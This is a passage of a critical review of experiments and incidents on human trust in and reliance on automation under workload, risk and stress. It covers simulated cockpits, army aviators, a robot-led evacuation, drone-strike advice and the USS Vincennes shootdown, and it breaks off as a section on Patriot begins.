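In the 2022 experiment, Sato and colleagues increased the load by adding the fuel task. This time participants noticed the difference in tracking difficulty, rating their workload at 77 with hard tracking and 66 with easy tracking. The researchers also varied the importance of tracking by giving each participant a personal accuracy target after practice. The target was stricter than the participant's practice average for one group and more lenient for the other, which freed attention for the gauges and the tanks. The paper calls this second group "equal priority".

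Sato and colleagues expected load to lower trust among participants who put tracking first, because they would have the least attention to spare for the alarm, but the opposite happened.

| Experiment and group | Trust with easy tracking | Trust with hard tracking | Bayes factor for an effect of load |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020, no penalty | 46.31 | 42.84 | 0.75 |
| 2020, threat of a repeat | 45.21 | 48.47 | 1.88 |
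| 2022, equal priority | 45.53 | 40.41 | 16.64 |
| 2022, tracking first | 42.82 | 42.82 | 0.25 |

The drop in the equal-priority group, about one point on each twelve-point statement, is the best evidence in the table that load lowers trust. In the group that put tracking first, the average did not change. Sato and colleagues suggest that this group focused so firmly on tracking that its members could shift little attention to the alarm at either level of difficulty. That may be right, but they proposed it after their prediction had failed, and each group had only 17 members after exclusions.

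A later experiment, reported in *Number of interrupting events influences response time in multitasking* (Sato, Jackson and Yamani, 2024), varied how often spoken messages interrupted people. Harder tracking again lowered trust in the alarm, but more frequent interruptions did not. Wickens's multiple-resource theory may explain why, since tracking and monitoring both require vision, while listening to a message mostly does not. A busy radio may therefore reduce an operator's trust in an automated system less than a second screen would. The experiment did not isolate this effect, however, because tracking also differs from the messages in other ways, such as being continuous rather than brief.

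### Did busy people miss the feedback?

Sato's group usually explains the loss of trust by saying that busy people look at the alarm less, miss feedback, and so misjudge how well it works. The eye movements from the 2022 experiment fit the first part of this explanation. When tracking went from easy to hard, the share of time participants spent looking at the tracking display rose from 32% to 46%, and the share for the monitoring display fell from 13% to 11%.

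However, two percentage points of a 20-minute session is only 24 seconds, or a little over half a second of looking lost for each of the 40 warnings. Participants also still responded correctly to most real warnings, which required finding the faulty gauge, so they must have looked. They made mistakes on 9% of real warnings when tracking was hard and 6% when it was easy, a difference of less than one warning in a session with 28 real ones. For false alarms, the data favoured no difference in errors between easy and hard tracking. Busy participants therefore seem to have seen nearly the same successes and failures as the others.

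Participants may still have forgotten whether the alarms were correct. A person can reset a light correctly and return to the joystick before registering that the alarm was wrong again, and nobody asked participants how many false alarms they had seen. But missing or forgetting outcomes at random should make people's impressions of a machine more varied, as in the example of the five checks, and not lower on average. These lapses could explain a fall in average trust only if busy people lose track of the alarm's successes more than its failures, or distrust a machine when they know little about it.

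The wording of the questionnaire suggests a simpler explanation. All five statements about performance-based trust mention the participant's own performance, such as "The automated aid's advice consistently helps me perform well." When tracking was hard, participants' average tracking error rose from about 25 to 45. They may have rated the alarm lower because they were doing badly, even if they thought it was as accurate as before. The 2022 experiment also included an older questionnaire with statements that do not mention the user's performance, such as "The system is reliable." Its scores gave no evidence that load affected trust. Sato and colleagues attribute the discrepancy to how the questionnaires were developed, one from theory and the other from a study of words that people associate with trust. Under either explanation, a result that appears on only one of two trust scales is weak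 evidence that workload makes people distrust machines.

An experimenter could separate these explanations by asking participants what percentage of the warnings had been real. If busy participants gave lower figures, they would have misjudged the alarm. If they gave the same figures but still reported less trust, their lower trust would come from how they felt about the alarm or their own performance.

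### What army pilots said and what they did

The students had to respond to every warning, so these experiments provide little evidence about whether load makes people choose to rely on a machine. Ranes, Vogl and Atchley (2025), in *The Relationship Between Trust, Control, and Automation Reliance in High-Demand Aviation Tasks*, gave that choice to 17 US Army aviators with an average of nearly 2,200 flight hours. The aviators completed four trials of about five minutes each on an army version of the task battery, with tracking, monitoring, fuel and radio tasks running at once. They could hand any task to automation at any time, which the researchers call delegation. If an aviator's performance on a task dropped below a certain level, a prompt suggested automating it, and accepting the suggestion counted as compliance. The automation was 70% reliable in two trials and 90% in the other two.

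Aviators with a stronger general tendency to trust automation also reported more trust after the trials. Neither measure was significantly related to how often they delegated, how often they complied or how long they left the automation on.

The task mattered much more. Each of the 17 aviators had four trials, which gives 68 opportunities to delegate each task.

| Task | Trials in which aviators delegated it | Share |
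|---|---|---|
| Fuel | 59 of 68 | 87% |
| Tracking | 51 of 68 | 75% |
| Radio | 25 of 68 | 37% |
| Monitoring | 24 of 68 | 35% |

Fuel management and tracking need constant attention, so an aviator who hands them to automation has more attention for other tasks. This is sensible, and she can do it without any particular opinion of how trustworthy the automation is.

Workload ratings were higher when aviators followed a prompt (20.78 on average) than when they did not (15.85). Trust had no detectable part in this difference, although it otherwise resembles the deference that the common account predicts. The difference also does not show that aviators deferred too much. Task scores were about one point higher for every additional 10% of the time that aviators spent with automation on, so the busy aviators who accepted help were probably right to do so.

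The link between workload and compliance is also only a correlation. The researchers varied the order of easy and difficult periods within a trial, but this order had no significant effect on the use of automation. The aviators' own reports of how busy they were did predict compliance. Something else, such as a task that was going badly, could have made them both feel busy and accept help.

The apparent lack of a link between trust and behaviour is uncertain because 17 people are very few for a study of individual differences. At this sample size, a simple correlation must reach about 0.48 to be statistically significant. The correlation between stated and actual reliance in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* would have been below that threshold. Ranes and colleagues can therefore rule out a very close link between what pilots say and what they do, but not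 a moderate one.

The aviators used the 90% reliable automation no more than the 70% reliable automation. This could reflect poor calibration, but the researchers created the difference by adjusting how quickly the automation responded and how far it let a task drift, which a pilot busy with four tasks may not notice in five minutes. Even for a pilot who did notice, using the weaker automation could still have been better than doing everything by hand.

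Other research suggests that people can change their behaviour towards a machine without changing their stated trust in it. In *Effects Of Automation Reliability And Trust On System Monitoring Performance* (2018), participants used the same task battery for three half-hour trials with automation that was either 50% or 90% reliable. They monitored the more reliable automation less well, as theories of complacency predict, but trust seemed to explain little of the difference. Hoff and Bashir, in their 2015 review, cite a 2004 experiment by David Biros and colleagues for the view that people with a heavy workload use automation more to keep up, regardless of how much they trust it. If so, trust predicts reliance least well when people are busiest, and a commander learns little about whether an overloaded crew will follow a machine by asking how much they trust it.

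### Learning from one event to the next

Questionnaires given in the middle or at the end of a session measure trust at that point, but not how it developed. To update their trust, operators have to notice what the machine did, compare it with what they expected, and combine the result with what they remember. Load could disrupt any of these steps. *How Cognitive Load Affects Dynamic Trust Calibration in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026) examines how load affects the way people update their trust from one trial to the next. According to its subtitle, it presents evidence that load affects some routes of updating but not others.

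An experiment on trust between people suggests one form a selective effect could take. In *Effects of Cognitive Load on Trusting Behavior*, participants played a trust game, deciding how far to trust a partner who might not repay that trust. The partner was really a computer program that imitated a human player. Some participants had to remember a string of characters or listen to an unpleasant noise while they played. Both groups trusted their partner less than participants who did neither. Under load, participants' next moves also depended more on the partner's last move and less on their own earlier strategy.

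If people treat automated teammates in the same way, overload would make their trust fluctuate more. Suppose again that an operator's estimate of her computer's accuracy moves a fifth of the way towards each new result, where a correct warning counts as 100% and a wrong one as 0%. If her estimate is 70%, one error lowers it to 56%. If load makes her forget the computer's earlier record, she might move half of the way instead. From 70%, one error would then lower her estimate to 35%, and one success would raise it to 85%. With a computer that is 70% accurate, her estimate would typically be off by about 26 points, compared with 15 points when she moves by a fifth. Over a long watch, it would still average 70%. A questionnaire given to many operators could therefore fail to detect the problem, even though each of them would trust the computer too much after a lucky run and too little after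 a mistake.

Trust was lower under load in the trust game, as Karpinsky's and Sato's groups found with alarms, but the analogy has limits. Participants in the game believed they were dealing with another person, who might keep the money out of greed, whereas a faulty alarm has no motives. The researchers also measured trust differently, by observing how much people entrusted to their partner in the game and by asking people to rate a machine in the cockpit.

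### Several machines at once

Operators increasingly supervise several automated systems at once, such as a group of drones. Researchers use the term system-wide trust when an operator forms a single judgment of all the systems, so that one faulty drone lowers her trust in the others. They call it component-specific trust when she judges each system by its own performance.

*Detecting automation failures in a simulated supervisory control environment* (2019) reports an experiment in which 96 people supervised automated displays that were 70%, 85% and 95% reliable. Everyone worked under both a low and a high workload. Participants detected fewer of the automation's failures when they were busy. They overlooked its misses about two and a half times as often as its false alarms, presumably because only a false alarm draws attention to itself. An operator who learns from the failures she notices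 will therefore underestimate how often the automation misses something, relative to how often it raises a false alarm. She may then comply with its warnings less than she should and rely on it too much when it gives none.

Participants divided their attention about equally among the three displays, as measured by eye movements, and detected failures almost equally well on each. The researchers take this as evidence that people default to system-wide trust when they monitor several machines.

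Busy operators catch fewer failures when they check all displays equally than when they focus on the least reliable one. Suppose three displays each handle 100 events and produce 30, 15 and 5 failures, and an operator has time to check only 100 of the 300 events. She will catch about 17 of the 50 failures if she spreads her checks evenly, but 30 if she checks only the worst display. If she had time to check every event, she would catch all 50, so failing to tell the machines apart does no harm until she is short of attention.

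But people can look at three machines equally without trusting them equally. Participants may have suspected that one display was worse and still scanned all three out of habit, or because they thought a good supervisor should. Testing this would require asking them to rate each display separately. The experiment also gives little reason to blame overload for the lack of discrimination, because participants spread their attention evenly even when their workload was low. In Lee and See's examples, the people who judged each controller separately were operating the controllers and could see the effect of each fault, which may have made it easier to tell which machine had caused it.

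The army aviators also treated their automation differently depending on the task, delegating fuel and tracking far more often than radio and monitoring. They based this distinction on the kind of work rather than the automation's reliability. An operator with four drones of the same type doing the same job could not distinguish between them by task. She would have to learn from experience which one makes mistakes while also attending to the other three.

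## Experiments on risk, stress and perceived threat

A careless student in the simulated cockpit risked nothing worse than having to repeat a dull task, whereas a missile could kill the warship's operator and everyone she works with. Researchers have used cover stories, money, public speaking, virtual heights and artificial smoke to try to recreate some of this danger in experiments.

Knowing that an operator feels threatened is not enough to predict whether she will rely on her computer more or less, because it also matters what she fears. If she fears an approaching aircraft, she has a reason to want the computer's help. But she may also fear the computer, for example because it can launch missiles by itself and might shoot down an airliner, which gives her a reason to watch it closely or switch it off.

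Raising the stakes often increases both fear of the situation and fear of the machine, because a mistake would be more serious. The two fears are also hard to separate in a partly automated car. In *On-road trust and perceived risk in Level 2 automation*, Stapel, Gentner and Happee examined the ratings, behaviour and physiology of 30 people who drove a Toyota Corolla with driving support. A driver who reports a high risk in such a car may be afraid of the truck in front or may not trust the car to brake for it.

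### Choosing between a person and a machine

Lyons and Stokes (2011), in *Human–Human Reliance in the Context of Automation*, asked 40 people to choose routes for a military convoy. A human adviser recommended a route, and an automated map gave information that could point to a different one. The risk of attack was low, moderate or high, depending on the scenario. People followed the human adviser less when the risk was high, but their reported intentions to rely on him or on the map did not differ with risk.

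Hoff and Bashir take this as a sign that danger makes people favour automation. A simpler explanation is that the adviser gave no reasons for the route he recommended, which in the high-risk scenario contradicted the record of past attacks. People might have rejected the same advice from a machine.

Pearson, Welk and Mayhorn gave 126 students a single choice of this kind (*In Automation We Trust?*). An intelligence officer recommended one route in a 30-second video, while the map supported another. Students rated the risk afterwards; the researchers did not vary it. Those who perceived more risk trusted the officer more. The standardised coefficient was 0.23, with a 95% interval of about 0.07 to 0.39 calculated from its standard error. Perceived risk did not significantly predict trust in the map.

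Because the students rated the risk after hearing the officer, their trust in him may have affected their risk ratings, rather than the reverse. Someone who believed what he said about the dangers of the city would probably both trust him and consider the mission risky. Pearson, Welk and colleagues, in *Differences in Trust between Human and Automated Decision Aids*, evidently describe the same 126 students and also report which route they chose. Slightly more students followed the officer than the map, but the difference was not significant, and perceived risk did not significantly predict their choice.

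*Trust and Calibration in AI-Mediated Decision Support Under Conditions of Risk* describes a 2024 experiment by Fahnenstich and colleagues in which high risk lowered trust in an AI adviser relative to a human one. The risk affected stated trust more than actual reliance. Lyons and Stokes, by contrast, had found a change in behaviour but not in stated intentions. These experiments give little reason to think that danger generally makes people prefer either machine or human advisers.

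### Raising the cost of a mistake

Higher stakes can change how often people should check a machine even if they trust it the same amount. Suppose an operator correctly believes that her computer is wrong one time in ten, whatever the stakes, and that a check always reveals the error but takes effort worth one point. If an error loses her five points, a check saves her half a point on average, so she should skip it. If an error loses her 50 points, a check saves her five on average, so she should make it.

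Hoesterey and Onnasch tested the effect of physical danger in virtual reality. Participants repaired transmitters on an imaginary planet. Before walking out on a ramp, they had to work out the state of the atmosphere from four readings and protect the ramp with the right alloy. If they made a mistake and did not get back in time, the ramp broke and they seemed to fall for a second and a half. The ramp was half a metre above the ground in the low-risk condition and far higher in the high-risk condition. Participants used one of two automated aids, neither of which ever made a mistake. One helped 31 participants gather and analyse information, and the other recommended a diagnosis to 34 participants.

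The height did not affect how much participants said they trusted the aid. Those who received a diagnosis checked fewer of the readings themselves, as in earlier research on automation, but the difference was much smaller when they were high up. Danger therefore made people more careful but not more distrustful. Their extra checks found no errors because the aid was always correct, which participants could not have known beforehand.

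The researchers excluded three people who had never checked the aid and one who met their criterion for a fear of heights. Another participant stopped after first experiencing the height. These decisions may be sensible in a laboratory, but they left the study without some of the most trusting and most frightened people.

Stakes may also affect whether trust influences behaviour. Chancey and Handley (2016), in *Trust and the Compliance–Reliance Paradigm*, had 88 people perform a simulated flight task with a warning system that was 90% or 60% reliable. Some participants believed that poor performance would lengthen the session without extra pay. False alarms changed how far people complied with warnings, and missed events changed how far they relied on the system when it gave no warning. Trust helped to explain how false alarms affected behaviour among participants who expected a longer session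 for poor performance, but the analysis found no such role for trust in the other group.

This makes sense because a person with nothing to lose can follow a system she distrusts. It may partly explain why stated trust and behaviour are only weakly related in many experiments. However, an effect that is significant in one group and not in another does not by itself show that the groups differ.

Shaw (2022), in *Evaluating factors that affect trust calibration*, used money to create risk. Thirty people each received $50 and stood to lose either $10 or $40 if they scored too low. For seven minutes, they used four drones to stop enemies from reaching a no-fly zone, while an autonomous teammate protected a neighbouring area with four more. People with $40 at stake intervened more often in the teammate's area. Shaw concludes that people under high risk may rely too little on automation and give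 themselves unnecessary work.

The scoring rules show when an intervention was worthwhile. A participant who destroyed a "red" enemy in the teammate's area earned 30 points. If she left it to the teammate, she gained 50 points when the teammate destroyed it and lost 30 when it got through. If *p* is the teammate's chance of success, leaving the enemy alone pays when

50*p* − 30(1 − *p*) > 30

which means that *p* must be above 75%. The smaller rewards and penalties for "orange" enemies give the same threshold. This assumes that the participant would certainly have destroyed the enemy and did not neglect her own area to do so.

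More enemies got through in the teammate's area than in the participants' own, so some interventions may have been sensible. The $40 group also let fewer enemies through overall, although its scores were not significantly higher. Its members may have intervened because they were trying harder everywhere, not because they trusted the teammate less. Shaw's report gives no test statistics for these comparisons, so the strength of the evidence is hard to judge.

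### Higher stakes and slower decisions

*Raising the Stakes* (Johnson, 2026) reports an experiment in which people with more at stake appeared to think for longer and still accept more wrong advice. This contrasts with the common account that people under pressure follow machines because they think less. Participants judged whether block-shaped creatures in 40 images had an invented bone disease. They did this first without help, then again with the images in a different order and an AI system's diagnosis for each, which was wrong for 12 of them.

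In the low-stakes group, the disease was mild and participants could lose a bonus of £1.50 if their accuracy fell below 75%. In the raised-stakes group, it was life-threatening, and they could lose £4.50 if their accuracy fell below 90%. After exclusions, the groups had 24 and 28 members. Johnson had predicted that higher stakes would make people more accurate and less likely to follow wrong advice.

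Higher stakes did not make people more accurate. The raised-stakes group also gave the wrong answer more often when the AI was wrong (*r* = 0.27, implying p ≈ 0.05). Johnson calls this over-reliance, but it includes errors that participants would have made without the AI. Relative self-reliance, which excludes those errors, had a median of 42% in the low-stakes group (95% interval about 30% to 60%) and 33% in the raised-stakes group (a narrow interval, with both ends rounding to 30%). The difference narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.054). Relative AI reliance was 61% and 67%, with no clear evidence of a difference (p = 0.51).

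Johnson reports that the raised-stakes group took significantly longer to decide when the AI helped, by 0.44 standard deviations. With groups this small, a difference of that size should give a p-value of about 0.12, so the finding is less certain than reported. Median stated trust was 3.38 in both groups (p = 0.23).

Johnson then estimated how people's responses to advice changed when they spent longer on a decision. The table shows the odds ratio for each additional standard deviation of time, where a ratio above 1 means the outcome became more likely.

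| Outcome | Low stakes | Raised stakes |
|---|---|---|
| Keeping a right answer against wrong advice | 3.09 | 0.99 |
| Correcting a wrong answer after right advice | 0.58 | 0.84 |

In the low-stakes group, slower decisions went with more independence, whether or not the person was right. The odds ratio for keeping a right answer was 3.09, with a wide interval (1.03 to 7.03). A ratio of that size would raise a 40% chance of keeping it to 67%. The estimates for the raised-stakes group combine the effect of time with the difference between the groups. The ratio between the groups' odds ratios was 0.32 for keeping right answers (0.13 to 0.78), which is statistically credible. It was 1.45 for correcting wrong answers, but that interval (0.86 to 2.53) includes 1, which would mean no difference.

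For people with more at stake, the odds ratio of 0.99 suggests that taking longer made almost no difference to whether they kept a right answer. Slower decisions lost their apparent benefit under higher stakes but did not become harmful, although Johnson writes that these people deferred increasingly to wrong advice as they took longer. Even the benefit in the low-stakes group might not come from deliberation, because people may also take longer over harder images.

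This doesn't support the idea that people always follow wrong advice because they think too little. Johnson suggests that the images left participants unsure of their own judgment, so those under pressure may have deferred to the AI or felt that it shared the responsibility. Another possible explanation, based on evidence-accumulation models, is that people with more at stake wait for stronger evidence but rely on the machine's advice if looking longer reveals nothing new. It is also unclear how different the stakes felt, because both groups gave the importance of the diagnosis a median rating of 5 out of 5 (p = 0.69).

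### Stress and emotion

In *Stress and Motivation on Reliance Decisions with Automation*, McGuire and Bernkopf used the Trier Social Stress Test, in which people give a speech and do mental arithmetic in front of evaluators. They also offered some participants money to motivate them. Participants then learned a pattern with advice from two AI partners that alternated every ten rounds, one more reliable than the other.

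Stress and motivation affected decisions to rely on the more reliable partner, and motivation had the larger effect. Both had little or no effect on reliance on the less reliable one. People took longer to reject advice than to accept it, especially advice from the more reliable partner. Motivated people under high stress took the longest.

McGuire and Bernkopf suggest that people took longer to decide against the reliable partner because they were thinking more deliberately. But the delay could also reflect the conflict between the partner's advice and their own view. Loft's participants were also slower when they answered correctly despite wrong advice. Under either explanation, stress did not simply make people accept advice quickly and without thought. The experimenters observed whether people relied on the AI, so their results do not show whether stress changed people's trust in it.

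*Role of Effective Communication in Trust Building* (Khan and Buck, 2019) summarises a series of studies on emotions and trust in drones. In one, people who imagined a high-risk drone operation expected to feel more nervous, resentful and lonely, and less happy and proud, than people who imagined a safer one. The participants only imagined these operations, and people can be wrong about how they would react.

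In a later study by the same group, 57 people played a video game in which they flew a drone and received warnings of possible system failures. The warnings were more reliable for some players than for others, and half the players heard after each warning whether it had been correct. Players who reported more positive emotions trusted the system more, while those who reported more hostility and loneliness trusted it less. Annoyance may make a player distrust a system, but a faulty system can also cause both the annoyance and the distrust.

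Players who heard whether the warnings were correct trusted the system less and reported more negative emotions, yet facial-analysis software detected fear in them less often. Players with more reliable warnings showed more anger and frustration. If the software was right, people can trust a machine less even while showing less fear.

### Heart rate, sweat and brain activity

Because stated trust can differ from behaviour, some researchers look for physical signs of trust in heart rate and skin conductance, which rises when sweat glands become active. The part of the nervous system that prepares the body for action raises both. Both also respond to fear, effort, surprise and excitement, and neither shows which of these is responsible. An operator whose heart races when her computer marks an aircraft as hostile may doubt the warning, or she may believe it and fear an attack.

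Suppose a sensor detects arousal in 80% of the moments when an operator distrusts her computer, and detects arousal caused by workload or fear in 40% of the moments when she trusts it. If she distrusts it 10% of the time, 8 moments in every 100 involve both distrust and arousal, while 36 involve arousal without distrust. An alarm that treated arousal as distrust would be right only 18% of the times it sounded. It would do worse in an emergency, when she is aroused almost constantly.

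An experimenter can reduce this problem by varying the machine's reliability while keeping the danger the same. But a less reliable machine can also create more work and frustration, which both cause arousal. Only a measure that responds to trust and not to these other states would solve the problem.

Brain activity is a similarly ambiguous measure of trust. In *Using fNIRS to Identify Transparency- and Reliability-Sensitive Markers of Trust*, Eloy, Doherty and colleagues (2022) used infrared light to track oxygen in the blood near the surface of the brain. Their 38 participants worked in pairs with an automated agent to place crime-prevention resources on a map of Denver. Earlier studies had linked the dorsolateral prefrontal cortex to trust, but this area also becomes more active when a task is mentally demanding, as it did in this experiment. Activity there may therefore mean that a person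 distrusts the agent or is just thinking hard.

Eloy and colleagues conclude that it is feasible to use brain activity in the 15 seconds before the decision to predict whether someone will trust the agent. They note that earlier findings are hard to combine because researchers used different tasks and definitions of trust. A signal that predicts trust in one task could reflect something else about that task.

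Bales, Hayman and colleagues (2025), in *An EEG-network-metric based approach to real-time trust inference in human-autonomy teaming*, recorded electrical activity from 62 points on the scalp while ten students supervised a simulated robot arm placing equipment on the International Space Station. The arm placed items with 90% accuracy in some trials and 30% in others. Participants moved a slider whenever their trust changed, and the researchers tried to predict the slider's position from the participants' brain activity. Measures of how different brain regions interacted generally predicted it better than measures of how active each region was.

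The method needed a separate statistical model for each person. Median slider positions ranged from 0.21 to 0.74 across people, although everyone saw about the same number of correct and incorrect placements. At best, the models can predict where a particular person would put the slider, which may not match the robot's accuracy.

The models may also perform worse outside the experiment. Each used 30 measures chosen from 170, although one participant reported trust only 66 times. The researchers randomly divided the reports into a set for building the model and a set for testing it, so reports made close together could end up in different sets. A slow change such as growing tiredness could then help predict trust within the session but not the next day. The researchers also left out the slower brain rhythms to avoid distortion from blinking, but some of these rhythms reflect working memory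 and fatigue.

### Following a robot out of a building

The best-known experiment on trust in a machine during an apparent emergency is *Overtrust of Robots in Emergency Evacuation Scenarios* (2016) by Paul Robinette, Wenchen Li and colleagues. A robot labelled as an emergency guide led each participant to a meeting room. It took an efficient route for half of the 26 people in the main experiment, but for the other half it first went into the wrong room and drove in circles. While the participants were in the meeting room, the researchers filled the corridor with artificial smoke and set off a fire alarm.

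When participants opened the door, they saw the robot pointing to an exit at the back of the building. They had come in through a different door, marked with exit signs. All 26 followed the robot, including the 13 who had seen it make a mistake a few minutes earlier. Because the sample was so small, the true rate among those who had seen the mistake could still be about 75%. Afterwards, 21 of the 26 said that following the robot meant they trusted it.

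In two follow-up studies with five people each, the researchers made the robot appear to break down before the emergency, and nearly all of the participants still went where it pointed. In another study with six people, the robot pointed to a dark room with furniture blocking the way. Two people followed its directions, two stayed beside it until an experimenter fetched them, and two left the way they had come in.

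These results show that people may follow a robot after it has made an obvious mistake. Whether fear made them do so is unclear, because no comparison group faced the same choice without smoke or an alarm. In the researchers' earlier computer simulations, people were less willing to follow a robot after it made a mistake, but danger may not explain the different results, because a physical robot differs from a simulated one in many other ways.

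The study also had no group that saw an illuminated arrow in place of the robot. People may have followed the robot because it looked like part of the building's emergency equipment, which they would reasonably assume had information they lacked. In the main experiment, the robot pointed to an exit, and participants could not know whether the fire was between them and the door they had used. Following the robot may have been sensible even for someone who doubted its ability to find a meeting room.

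Obedience to the experimenter is another possible explanation. At the start, the researchers had asked participants to follow the robot, and some may have thought the instruction still applied. In the 1960s, Stanley Milgram found that many people would give someone what they believed to be severe electric shocks if an experimenter told them to continue. Following a robot down a corridor is a much smaller request, and participants who suspected the fire was staged had even less reason to refuse. To separate obedience from trust, researchers could tell some participants before the alarm that they were free to choose any route.

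### Killing on a robot's advice

In *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (2024), Colin Holbrook, Daniel Holman and colleagues asked people to choose targets for simulated drone strikes. Participants saw a rapid series of images, each with a symbol that marked the people in it as enemies or civilians. One image then reappeared without its symbol, and participants had to remember whether it showed enemies or civilians. A robot agreed or disagreed with their answer at random. Participants could then change their answer before deciding whether to fire a missile.

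To make the task feel serious, the researchers showed participants pictures of civilians, including children, and of the destruction caused by drone strikes, and urged them to treat the decisions as real. They also told participants that the robot could be wrong. One experiment compared a physical robot with one on a screen, and another compared virtual robots that looked more or less human.

When the robot disagreed, the 135 people in one experiment reversed their judgment in about 58% of cases, and the 423 people in the other did so in about 67%. Their first judgments were right about 70% of the time, but after the robot's advice their accuracy fell to roughly 50%, about chance level. People were more likely to change their minds if they were less confident or thought the robot was more intelligent. The robot's physical presence made no clear difference, and a human appearance increased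 its influence only slightly.

The robot's advice was random, so participants trusted it more than they should have. But they had little chance to find this out, since nobody told them after each decision whether they or the robot had been right. Suppose a participant thought she had a 60% chance of remembering a symbol correctly and assumed that the robot was right 75% of the time. If their errors were independent, she should have changed her answer whenever the robot disagreed. Her mistake was to assume that the robot was accurate, and she could have made it just as easily while reasoning calmly and carefully.

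The experiments had no version in which mistakes harmed nobody, such as sorting pictures of fruit, so they cannot show whether the prospect of killing civilians changed how much people deferred. They also had no human adviser who gave the same random advice. People often change their minds when another person contradicts them about something they saw only briefly, so the effect may depend little on the adviser being a robot.

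Participants may also have assumed that the researchers would not provide a useless adviser, especially in a study about working with robots. If so, they were trusting the researchers as much as the machine. The way the images appeared may matter too. The cadets in Salatino and colleagues' drone simulation, where AI advice had no reported effect on attacks, could study the details of each case, whereas Holbrook's participants had to rely on a fleeting memory they could not check.

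The danger in this experiment was also to other people. A participant could feel guilty about killing an imaginary civilian without feeling threatened herself. The warship's operator has to decide whether an aircraft is an airliner while fearing for her own life, and neither this experiment nor the evacuation reproduced both the decision and the fear.

### Danger that people can leave

Ethics boards do not allow researchers to put participants in real danger, and participants must be free to stop. Anyone who became too frightened in Hoesterey and Onnasch's virtual world could take off the headset. People feel threatened only if they doubt that they can cope, and a participant who knows that she can end the experiment always has a way to cope, even if her heart is racing, whereas the operator on the warship cannot escape the missile by choosing to stop.

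## Accident investigations, wartime use and operators' accounts

On 3 July 1988, during a gunfight in the Persian Gulf, the crew of the American cruiser USS *Vincennes* shot down Iran Air Flight 655 and killed all 290 people on board. The ship carried Aegis, a system that tracks aircraft by radar and controls the ship's missiles. Aegis also recorded the aircraft's path and the buttons the crew pressed, so investigators could compare what the system showed with what the crew did and later remembered.

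### A climbing airliner reported as a diving fighter

Iranian gunboats had fired near the *Vincennes*'s helicopter that morning, and the ship had been shooting at them since 6:43 Greenwich Mean Time. One of its guns jammed, so the ship turned to keep the other pointed at the boats. It turned so sharply at 30 knots that books and loose equipment fell off the consoles. Meanwhile, Iran Air Flight 655 took off from Bandar Abbas, an airport the Iranian air force also used. The U.S. Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight 655* (1988), led by Rear Admiral William Fogarty, reconstructed the next seven minutes.

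| Time | What Aegis recorded | What the crew did |
|---|---|---|
| 6:47 | Aircraft 47 nautical miles away at 900 feet, sending a code that any aircraft may use | Labelled it "unknown, assumed enemy" |
| 6:50 | 34 miles, 6,160 feet, same code | Reported a military code associated with Iranian F-14 fighters |
| 6:51 | 29 miles, 7,000 feet | One officer called out that it might be a commercial flight, and the captain raised his hand in reply |
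| 6:53 | 16 miles, 11,230 feet | Soon afterwards, began to report that it was descending |
| 6:54:05 | About 12 miles, over 12,000 feet, still climbing | Turned the firing key |
| 6:54:43 | 8 miles, 13,500 feet | First missile hit |

The captain, Will Rogers, learned of the aircraft about three minutes and 40 seconds before he decided to fire, and he spent most of that time on the gunboats. He depended on an officer beside him for the air picture, and that officer depended on two petty officers. The officer could have checked the altitude on the console in front of him. He told investigators that "data to me doesn't mean anything, because I reacted to people", meaning colleagues he had found reliable.

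The crew trusted each other's reports over the data from Aegis, which is nearly the opposite of the deference to machines that the common account predicts. Fogarty concluded that Rogers might not have fired on the airliner if he had used only the Aegis data.

The case better fits the idea that people who must decide quickly give more weight to what they already expect. The crew had good reasons to expect an attack. Intelligence reports had warned of one over the Fourth of July weekend, Iran had recently moved F-14s to Bandar Abbas, and a missile attack on another American ship, USS *Stark*, had killed 37 sailors the year before. After the report of the military code, the petty officer who coordinated tactical information queried the aircraft again and received only the ordinary code, but he remained convinced that it was an F-14.

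The first error, though, was partly due to the equipment, and a calm operator could have made it too. The petty officer in charge of identification had selected the aircraft on his screen as it left Bandar Abbas and kept it selected for almost 90 seconds. The symbol on the screen moved with the aircraft, but the device that read identification signals stayed aimed at the airport until someone moved it by hand. The main tracking data were correct, but a second display showed the crew a real signal that Fogarty's team thought had probably come from a military aircraft on the ground.

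The altitude error is harder to blame on the equipment. The tactical information coordinator reported, eventually by shouting, that the aircraft was descending, although his own console would have shown it climbing. Navy medical specialists proposed that he had unconsciously distorted the data to match what he already believed, which they called "scenario fulfillment". Fogarty also considered simpler explanations. Listeners may have mistaken the aircraft's distance, which was falling, for its altitude when the coordinator read it out, or he may have confused the two numbers himself. Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, suggested that the navy look into showing "ascending" or "descending" on the large screens, which would have made either mistake easier to catch.

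The evidence that stress caused these errors is indirect. The medical specialists arrived after the hearings had closed and were asked to explain a discrepancy that investigators had already found. They thought stress "may have played a major role". Before the Pentagon released the inquiry, The Christian Science Monitor's *Stress of first-time combat blamed for downing of Iranian jet* had reported, citing other press accounts, that the stress of first-time combat was the cause.

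The recorded button presses are more direct evidence of how people performed. When Aegis prompted the officer coordinating the ship's air defence to select a weapon, he repeatedly pressed the wrong buttons. Another operator asked more than twenty times for a radar to guide the missiles, because the officer had not completed the authorisation. But the officer was inexperienced and had qualified for the post only through on-the-job training, so his errors may reflect poor preparation as much as stress.

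USS *Sides*, about 18 miles away, provides a rough comparison because it tracked the same aircraft but was not fighting gunboats. Two of its crew took the aircraft for a civilian flight, and the captain noted its altitude as 11,000 feet, judged it harmless and turned his attention to another aircraft. This suggests that the gunfight mattered. However, the airliner was not heading for the *Sides*, and the captain also considered how far away it would pass and what an F-14 could do to a ship, so he could have judged it harmless even if he had believed it was a fighter.

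Senior officers disagreed about whether the errors changed the outcome. Crowe argued that Rogers would have had to treat any unidentified aircraft the same way if it came from a military airfield, flew towards his ship and ignored warnings. General George Crist, the head of US Central Command, thought the last report of a rapid descent "may have been pivotal". Crist also ordered a change to the guidance that told crews to label all aircraft from Iran as assumed enemies. Because of that guidance, the airliner was labelled an assumed enemy before anyone on the *Vincennes* had assessed it.

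Interface design thus explains the false code fairly well, and doctrine explains the first label. Pressure is most plausible as a cause of the altitude error and the officers' failure to check it. All these reviewers were judging the conduct of their own armed forces, and an explanation based on stress and lack of time spares individuals from blame.

### Crews who had learned to trust the machine

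Fifteen years later, the US Army's Patriot system shot down two friendly aircraft during the invasion of Iraq. Patriot detects missiles and aircraft by radar, classifies them by computer, and can fire at them with or without an operator's approval.

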